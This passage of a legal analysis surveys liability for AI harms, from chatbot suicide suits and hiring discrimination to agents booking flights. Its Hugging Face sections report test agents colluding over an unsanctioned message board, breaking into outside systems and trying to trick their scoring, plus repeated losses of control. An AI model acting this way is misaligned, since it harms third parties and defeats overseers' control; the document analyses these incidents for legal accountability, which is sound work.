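Courts remain divided on whether software is a product under strict liability law, although the title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* makes the change sound more settled. Conway's ruling binds no other judge. In California, a state judge, Carolyn Kuhl, decided that social media platforms are not products, while a federal judge assessed the platforms' features individually. Kuhl still let young users sue for negligence, so claimants who lose the product argument can often continue if they can prove carelessness.

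A defect may be just as difficult to prove. Claimants in design cases commonly have to show that the maker could have used a safer design, but developers don't write a model's answers line by line. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI may not fit the usual analysis for this reason. That seems too pessimistic for chatbots, because much of their safety depends on features around the model, such as filters, age checks and limits on long conversations. A claimant can propose a better filter without explaining how the model chose its words.

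When AI is built into a physical object, there is little question that the object is a product. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for his phone, and the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla. The company said it would appeal. The verdict shows that an American jury can apply ordinary product law to AI and divide responsibility between a distracted driver and the manufacturer.

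### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US federal law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a lie about a plumber, the plumber can sue the customer but not the review site. Courts have dismissed many claims against internet companies under this law, often before either side gathered evidence.

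Section 230's protection for content provided by others fits chatbots badly, because a chatbot's maker can hardly say that somebody else provided sentences its own system composed. At a US Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI which writes its own poetry might fall outside the protection. Companies have a stronger argument when a system mainly repeats or summarises what other people have written, as a search engine's AI summary does.

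Section 230 did not come up in Conway's ruling, but AI companies may raise it in later cases, according to National Law Review. The nearest guidance comes from social media litigation. *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg) reports that Judge Kuhl will not apply Section 230 as long as claimants don't try to hold a platform liable for allowing harmful posts to exist. The companies still have to answer for designs that allegedly addict children. In November 2025 a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defence and sent three cases to trial, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025).

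Trial judges made these rulings, and higher courts may disagree. But if Section 230 does not protect the design of a site where users write the posts, it is unlikely to protect the design of a chatbot that writes its own text.

### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help them show that a safer design was available.

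OpenAI disputes causation, saying that the chatbot told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Neither point settles causation, because a chatbot that often recommends help can still give dangerous advice, and courts in Florida and California let juries consider whether a company made an existing vulnerability worse.

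In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with eleven others. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Their case had been among the first, so they probably expected the move to delay it. The order paused every case, including arguments about whether the claims were legally valid, until a judge took over the group.

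The group had grown to about two dozen cases by July, and lawyers told the judge to expect at least 50, in litigation that could last for years (Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, a year after the Raines sued, the court was still organising the litigation, and the judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers and a committee to run the claimants' side (MLex (2026), *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

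Some claimants never used the chatbot. Two cases concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court, both blaming ChatGPT for the deaths. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case proceeds (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The taskforce takes a similar view of unforeseeable harm under English law. OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence, which the widow asked the court to reject in October (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI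 In Shooting Suit*).

Courts can sometimes act before the most serious harm occurs. In April 2026 a woman told a California judge that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot was feeding his delusions. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). She could ask for this order only because she knew who was threatening her and which product he used.

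Other claims have no obvious precedent. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule to reduce the drug that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A court might decide that the licensing rules don't apply to software, but the parents could still argue that the advice was negligent.

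On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately, using the same lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, when it had reason to know otherwise. Iowa also makes a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents. On the same day, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the families, was involved in new claims, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

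The states' claims are probably easier to win than the families'. The states don't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, or that it is a product. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so they can accept that a chatbot's output is speech and still win by showing that the company misled its customers. Bernard and Hendrix compare the states' claims to those that Meta settled with states in August. But penalties that a state wins don't necessarily go to the families.

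### Software that turns people down

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection came at 1.50 am, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 under federal discrimination law, although it only supplied the software to the employers.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company was the employers' agent. Federal law makes an employer's agents liable as well as the employer, and she thought employers had given Workday's software part of a traditional job, deciding whom to reject. A company that sells a spreadsheet would not be liable just because an employer sorts candidates with it. Lin saw no good reason to treat software that makes such decisions differently from a person who makes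 them, because doing so could leave a large gap in discrimination law. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose.

In May 2025 she provisionally allowed Mobley to represent other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that its software processed about 1.1 billion rejections in the relevant period. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Workday says it doesn't, and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

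Mobley's case is the strongest discrimination case so far for the claim that existing law can reach AI suppliers. It relies on a rule about agents that Congress wrote decades before anyone sold AI hiring software. Britain's Equality Act has a similar rule, so an English claimant could try the same argument, though nobody seems to have done so.

Two cases over automated screening ended in settlements. SafeRent, whose software scored rental applicants, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million and change its scoring for tenants with housing vouchers, after a judge refused to dismiss the claims. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 in 2023 over software that automatically rejected female job applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over. One applicant found this out by applying twice with different dates of birth and getting an interview when she gave the later one.

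### False accusations

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. The chatbot told him that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights charity. Walters had nothing to do with the case. The journalist checked, learned that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told the journalist that it couldn't open the document. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and as a public figure he had to go further and prove that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Cason did not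 accept that releasing a system known to make mistakes is careless in itself. Third, Walters admitted that he had lost nothing.

Walters' claim would almost certainly fail in England, where people can sue over a statement only if it caused serious harm or is likely to. So the ruling shows little about how courts would decide a stronger case, such as the one Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, brought against Google in 2025. The company alleged that customers had cancelled contracts after Google's AI summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Those customers, unlike the journalist in Walters' case, allegedly believed what they read. The first ground of the Walters ruling matters most for everyone else, because it suggests that a general warning can protect a developer.

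Women have sued Elon Musk's AI company over sexual deepfakes of them that its Grok chatbot generated. In September 2026, a California federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the company is liable.

### Britain and the European Union

No English court seems to have awarded damages to anyone hurt by an AI system's output. The best-known English rulings on generative AI concern copyright and lawyers who cited cases that a chatbot had made up. The most important English judgment on AI and individual rights came in 2020, when the Court of Appeal decided that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully on Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man. Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force hadn't properly checked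 whether the software was biased. Bridges won a declaration but no damages.

In 2024, Uber Eats paid a settlement to Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier who had been locked out of its app, so no judge decided whether the software had discriminated against him.

European courts have decided more, mostly under data protection law. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that produces scores for lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the agency can't avoid the rules by leaving the final refusal to the lender. This closes much of the gap left when a clerk confirms a refusal after barely looking at it. In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to a clear explanation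 of how a system used their data, and that a company claiming trade secrets must show them to a court or regulator, which decides what to disclose.

These rulings would help a nurse in Lyon or Cologne find out why the lender refused her. They came after Brexit, so British courts can consider them but don't have to follow them.

In a similar workplace case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that Uber had cut drivers off over alleged fraud with little more than symbolic human involvement, and ordered it to explain those decisions. The clearest European example on false statements is an interim ruling from September 2025, in which a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok repeating a false claim that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the chatbot's claim as the company's own, a step the Georgia judge did not have to take.

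### Which cases get decided

| Case | Alleged harm | Result or latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla (US) | Death and injury in a crash | Decided for the claimants, 2025; Tesla said it would appeal |
| Walters v. OpenAI (US) | False accusation of embezzlement | Decided for OpenAI, 2025 |
| Bridges v. South Wales Police (UK) | Unlawful facial recognition | Decided for Bridges, 2020; no damages |
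| SCHUFA (EU) | Refusal after an automated credit score | Decided for wider protection, 2023 |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria (EU) | Unexplained refusal of a phone contract | Decided for wider protection, 2025 |
| Uber drivers (Netherlands) | Automated loss of work | Decided largely for the drivers, 2023 |
| Rodgers v. Christie (US) | Murder after a risk score | Dismissed, 2020 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (US) | Suicide | Settled, 2026, after most claims survived |
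| Louis v. SafeRent (US) | Discrimination in housing | Settled, 2024 |
| EEOC v. iTutorGroup (US) | Age discrimination in hiring | Settled, 2023 |
| Manjang v. Uber Eats (UK) | Race discrimination at work | Settled, 2024 |
| Campact v. xAI (Germany) | False statement about funding | Interim order against xAI, 2025 |
| Mobley v. Workday (US) | Discrimination in hiring | Provisional nationwide group, 2025 |
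| Raine v. OpenAI and others (US) | Suicides and other harm | Filed; one judge managing the group |
| Lyons v. OpenAI (US) | Suicide after a killing | Filed; proceeding alongside a state case |
| Florida State University suit (US) | Death in a shooting | Filed; OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Grok deepfake suit (US) | Sexual images without consent | Filed; judge refused to pause it |

Of the seventeen cases, only the Tesla case ended with a judgment ordering a company to pay an injured person. It was also the most conventional, since it concerned a car crash.

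The cases in the table are not a representative sample of AI harms. People have to discover a harm before they can sue over it, and the iTutorGroup case came about because an applicant happened to try two different birthdates. They also need evidence. The families suing OpenAI often have their children's conversations, whereas a rejected borrower has one short email. The loss also has to be large enough to justify the cost of suing. American lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, and a child's death can lead to a very large award, but no lawyer will take the nurse's £900 claim on those terms.

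Defendants then decide which of the surviving cases to settle and which to fight. A company has good reason to settle when the claim is strong and the evidence embarrassing, as Google and Character.AI did, and to fight when the claim is weak, as OpenAI did against a man who admitted he had lost nothing. The published rulings may therefore make the law look less helpful to claimants than it is. Settlements also set no precedent, so later claimants have to make the same arguments again. Some disputes never reach a judge because the user agreed to private arbitration when signing up.

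Still, the cases partly support the experts who expect judges to adapt old rules. Conway adapted a case about a power cable, and Lin treated a software supplier as an agent. But both ruled before anyone had proved what the software did, and neither ruling binds another court. American judges also had more freedom to adapt the rules than English judges have. Florida's highest court adopted strict product liability itself, so a Florida judge can ask whether an app is enough like a product. An English judge can't stretch Parliament's definition of a product in the 1987 Act nearly as easily.

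English claimants also have less reason to sue, because damages for a death are much lower than in the United States and juries almost never decide such cases. English judges therefore may not soon get the same chance to develop the law, despite the large number of American lawsuits.

Courts adapt the law slowly even when claimants sue. Garcia's case ran from October 2024 to January 2026 and produced one substantial ruling, which was never tested because the case settled. In that time, California's legislators drafted and passed SB 243, the companion chatbot law, with her support.

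## Harm caused by AI agents acting on their own

In most court cases about AI so far, an AI system produced an answer or a score, and a person or company then acted on it. An AI agent carries out the task itself. It can search websites, fill in forms and pay with a saved card while its user is asleep, so a mistake may cost money before anyone can catch it.

### A £5,000 flight

Suppose a man in Leeds pays £15 a month for an AI agent that books travel. He asks it for a return flight to New York for his sister's wedding and tells it to spend at most £500. The agent finds nothing that cheap on the right dates and buys a non-refundable business-class ticket for £5,000.

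Under English law, a customer whose AI agent mistakenly books a £5,000 flight in his name probably has to pay the airline. Judges ask what a reasonable person in the airline's position would have understood, and the airline saw an ordinary booking. He could escape the contract if the airline must have known about the mistake. In 1939, a court refused to enforce an offer of hare skins at a price per pound because the buyer must have realised that the seller meant a price per piece. An airline that sells £5,000 tickets every day would probably have no reason to suspect a mistake.

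The closest modern ruling comes from Singapore. In 2017, trading software on a cryptocurrency exchange sold coins at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court decided in 2020 that the exchange had no right to reverse them. The judges looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, because the software couldn't know anything. It followed fixed rules, unlike an agent built on a language model, and English judges don't have to follow Singapore's rulings. They would still probably start by looking at what the programmer knew.

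The man would have been better protected if a human assistant had made the mistake. If he had told her to spend at most £500 and she had booked a £5,000 seat, she would have had no authority to make that contract. He would be bound only if he had given the airline reason to think she had it. Otherwise the airline would have to claim against her. Software can't hold authority or owe anyone money, so a judge would treat the booking as the man's own.

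The 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover flights. His bank has to refund payments he didn't authorise, but the bank would argue that he gave the agent his card for this purpose.

His best claim is against the company that sells the agent. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must provide services with reasonable care and skill, and paid digital content must be fit for its purpose. The company can't simply exclude those duties in its terms. Damages for breach of contract cover purely financial loss, so he could claim the extra £4,500, perhaps with a deduction for the better seat if he used it. He can use the conversation to prove his instruction, and the small claims procedure handles claims up to £10,000. This is one of the better-covered AI harms in England. His case would be much weaker if the agent had been free, because the rules on digital content mostly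 protect paying customers.

A regulator might help future customers. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It would probably investigate only if there were a pattern of complaints or an advertisement promising that the agent never overspends.

An American traveller would also be bound. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviews it. The Act lets someone undo a mistake they made while dealing with another party's software if that software gave them no chance to correct it, but it doesn't help when their own software made the mistake.

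If the flight is at least a week away, he has a day to notice, because federal rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to refund a booking cancelled within 24 hours. After that he is probably worse off than the man in Leeds. American software companies often limit their liability to a few months' fees and send disputes to private arbitration, and negligence law in most states doesn't cover purely financial loss.

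In the EU, whether a person is bound by a contract their AI agent makes depends mainly on national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2012, in a case about an online flight booking, that the person using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system. A traveller in Cologne is therefore bound by a booking his agent makes, but he may be able to cancel for mistake if he acts promptly and pays the airline for the costs it incurred by relying on the booking. In 2005 the same court let a shop cancel the sale of a laptop after faulty software had put the wrong price on its website. Lawyers disagree about whether an agent's bad choice counts as this kind of mistake.

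An EU directive on digital content also protects people who provide personal data instead of paying for an app, so a free AI agent is more likely to be covered in the EU than in England. Damages depend on national law, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover this kind of loss.

### When the victim is a stranger

The traveller at least had a contract with the company. Suppose his agent, searching for a cheaper seat, sends so many requests to a small tour operator's website that the site goes down for a weekend and the operator loses £8,000 in bookings. The operator has no contract with the traveller or the agent's developer, so it would have to rely mainly on a negligence claim.

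English law generally doesn't compensate a business for profits lost through someone's carelessness unless the loss results from damage to its property. In a 1972 Court of Appeal case, a contractor's workmen had carelessly dug through a cable and cut off power to a steelworks. The company recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have made from later batches while the power was off. A tour operator that lost only sales because of an AI agent's actions would probably recover nothing either. Most American states have a similar rule, though French law would compensate the operator if it could prove fault.

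If the agent had controlled a delivery robot that broke the operator's leg, the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products would apply. The gap in the law on lost sales predates AI, but agents could widen it, because one faulty update might send thousands of them to the same website.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known harm by AI agents to a third party happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company.

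About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, and took material from its internal systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

The fullest independent account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They took no payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick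 the scoring system.

The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, so their account is strong evidence of what the agents did and why. It is much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI was careless. Under their agreement with the company, they did not examine how well its safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did or how well OpenAI responded, all of which a judge would want to know.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations besides Hugging Face that its agents entered their systems. According to California, some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note for the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations,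 two of which hadn't noticed.

An employee whose birth date leaked would find it hard to get compensation. In Britain or the EU she could claim against her employer if its security was inadequate, but the employer was itself a victim of the break-in. OpenAI would probably deny legal responsibility for data its agents took without anyone at the company asking them to.

### California's case against OpenAI

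State officials reacted first. In August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company.

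Bonta relies on two old laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and he says that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested models in secure conditions under constant oversight. He also calls the company's testing a public nuisance, a type of claim once used mostly against smoke, noise and blocked roads. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation.

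California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses the idea of rogue AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims, but OpenAI would find it hard to deny the figure of 80 because it came from the company.

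According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that it cooperated, saying OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

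Anthropic's disclosures support Pusateri's claim that the problem is widespread. But using that claim as a defence could backfire, because a risk that every major lab has identified is foreseeable. American judges don't automatically excuse a company for doing what its competitors do. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugboat owners supplied radios.

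The nuisance claim may fail. In 2017 a California appeals court decided that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend the doctrine to a drug company's marketing of opioids. Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew because, under the California ruling, he has to show that the company understood the danger, which is much easier than showing that somebody there wanted to attack Hugging Face.

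The claim about misleading statements is more conventional, and he doesn't have to prove that anybody intended to deceive. The penalty for OpenAI would depend on how the judge counts violations. One for each of the 80 incidents would come to about $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could produce an enormous sum. None of the money would go to Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own case. In that case, OpenAI couldn't argue in its defense that the agents acted autonomously, because California's AB 316 rules that out.

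Bonta's two claims don't rest on SB 53, the state's law on powerful models, which had been in force for less than a year. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack qualifies. SB 53 was written for exactly this kind of company, but its thresholds may exclude the attack, while a general ban on misleading the public clearly applies.

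### Crimes that need a guilty mind

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who broke into Hugging Face in the same way would have committed a crime. It is much less clear that anyone committed a crime in this case.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Another offence covers recklessly causing damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that prosecutors could use the recklessness offence against a company that switched off a model's safeguards and left it with a route to the internet. A weakness in their theory is that the person must still have accessed the computer intentionally, because recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows.

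They rely partly on the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a program in 1988 that spread through thousands of computers and crashed many of them. A court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to cause damage, because he had meant the program to get into computers he had no right to use. OpenAI's engineers told their models to hack targets inside a test, so Morris's case does not settle the question unless an engineer also intended the models to enter somebody else's computers.

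Victims can sue under the same act only if somebody violated it, so they face the same difficulty. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order helps with enforcement but does not change the definition of the offence.

British law is no easier for prosecutors, because section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in the law for companies that negligently or recklessly release a system that can do serious harm online. The act also covers reckless damage to computers, but the accused must still have known that they lacked authorisation. EU countries' hacking laws are based on a 2013 directive that also concerns intentional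 access.

Under the British rule, a company whose AI agents hacked another company might not commit an offence. But a security engineer at the hacked company who followed the attackers back into their system to find out what they had taken might commit one, because she would know that she had no permission.

A prosecutor in England and Wales could look outside hacking law to public nuisance, a statutory offence since 2022 that covers people who recklessly cause serious harm to a section of the public. Nobody seems to have used it against a software developer. Parliament could instead create an offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous system, as Mishcon's question implies. Drafters would have to word it carefully, because a vague offence might stop security researchers who build and test hacking tools for good reasons.

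Civil law depends much less on state of mind, because negligence and product liability do not require proof that a company meant harm. Breach of contract usually requires neither intention nor carelessness, which is why the man in Leeds has a better claim than Hugging Face.

### Whose act is it?

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, led to the first federal appeals court ruling on agents and hacking law. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI out of the store. Perplexity did not comply, and declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal hacking law and its Californian equivalent.

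Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and ordered it to stay out, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case, then overturned it on 4 August.

The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The word refers to people and companies, and the appeal judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", so somebody else must have accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions but never contacted Amazon directly. The customer's browser did, so the judges decided that the customer had gained access and Perplexity hadn't. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit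 Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises developers that the design of the product decided the case. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts other websites from there. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity might owe compensation under other laws. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its customers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's browser.

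The ruling fits the flight example well. If an agent is a tool and its user is the one who acts, the man in Leeds bought the ticket. It works less well for Hugging Face, because there was no customer. OpenAI's agents ran in its own research environment, so the company is the obvious candidate for "whoever", but a prosecutor would still have to show intent within the company.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks what this means for users. If the developer has not accessed the site, a website owner may pursue the customers, who are easier to identify and less able to defend themselves. An ordinary shopper has little idea what her agent does on each site it visits or which terms it breaks.

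### What legal scholars propose

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI has no intentions, the law should judge it by objective standards, as it judges a driver by what a reasonable driver would have done. The people and companies that design and use the system would be responsible, and replacing an employee with software would not lower the standard they have to meet.

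This approach works well for the flight. A competent human assistant would not spend ten times her budget, so the company that sells the agent shouldn't escape liability by pointing out that nobody there meant it to happen. In the Hugging Face case, a judge would not need to find an engineer with a guilty mind. The court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested those models in that environment.

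One objection is that software makes different mistakes from people. An agent may book a thousand flights correctly and then make an error that no human assistant would, and it is unclear whether a court should judge the one booking or the whole record. Another objection is that people generally go to prison for what they chose to do, and in criminal law an objective standard would convict some who had no idea of the danger. That is a good reason to use the approach mainly for compensation and fines.

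In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, starts with the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. These agents know things their clients don't, have room to use their own judgement and may not be loyal. Clients usually respond by paying for good results, checking the work and suing over bad results. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes decisions very quickly and in ways nobody can fully explain. He proposes new technical and legal arrangements, including ways to make AI agents visible to the people who deal with them and clearer liability rules.

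Being able to identify AI agents would have mattered in both American disputes. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was attacking it but not whose agent it was. Amazon could not easily tell Comet's assistant from a person. But a compulsory label would also have let Amazon shut out a rival. Perplexity says this was the real purpose of the lawsuit, because an assistant that goes straight to the cheapest product undermines Amazon's advertising. A good rule would probably have to restrict what large platforms can do with the label.

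In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil of Touro Law Center in New York argues that developing the most advanced systems should be treated as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers pay for resulting harm even if they were careful. He would also require insurance and let courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. He reasons that a developer could never pay for a catastrophe, so the deterrent has to come earlier.

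Strict liability might lead a developer to hold back a system that would have made people safer overall. Compulsory insurance is hard to put in place because insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any. Some insurers have been moving away from the risk, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. If the law required cover that no insurer would sell, it would in effect ban the systems that needed it. However, insurers could begin to estimate the risk from the July attack and the 80 other incidents.

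In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems with the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue would have something to gain from cooperating with people and something to lose by attacking them. This depends on a system having lasting goals that money could serve, which is doubtful for a flight-booking agent. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use AI systems with legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. If the aim is only to compensate victims, compulsory insurance does that without making software a legal person.

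### A gap that Parliament closed

British law on self-driving cars has already moved responsibility from the user to the maker. The driver is ordinarily responsible for speeding or running a red light. Without a new rule, someone reading a book while an approved system drove could have been prosecuted for something she had no control over, or nobody could have been prosecuted at all.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows proposals by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart. While an approved system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. A company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives, and regulators can fine it or suspend its approval. The company commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety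 information or withholds safety information. Compensation is covered separately by the 2018 rule that the insurer pays the victim first.

A similar rule for shopping agents would make the developer pay for any purchase outside the user's limit. Developers would probably then ask for confirmation before large payments, a cheap precaution that would have saved the man in Leeds £4,500. But much of the 2024 Act would be hard to copy. Regulators approve each kind of vehicle before it drives itself, and compare it with a careful and competent human driver. A general-purpose agent may book flights and edit a company's accounts, and no single human standard covers both tasks. The Act is also largely untested, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

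### How far the EU AI Act reaches agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system covers software with varying levels of autonomy, which includes them. The duties that apply depend on what the agent does. An agent that ranks job applicants will fall under the high-risk rules from December 2027. Few duties apply to one that books flights, beyond making clear to people that they are dealing with AI, because spending a customer's money is not on the high-risk list.

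The duties on developers of general-purpose models matter more for an attack like the one in July. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

An event counts as a serious incident only if it causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A £4,500 loss falls far short. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify if the agents took personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If they took only test answers, the break-in would be hard to fit within this definition. Near misses do not count, although regulators could learn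 a lot from them.

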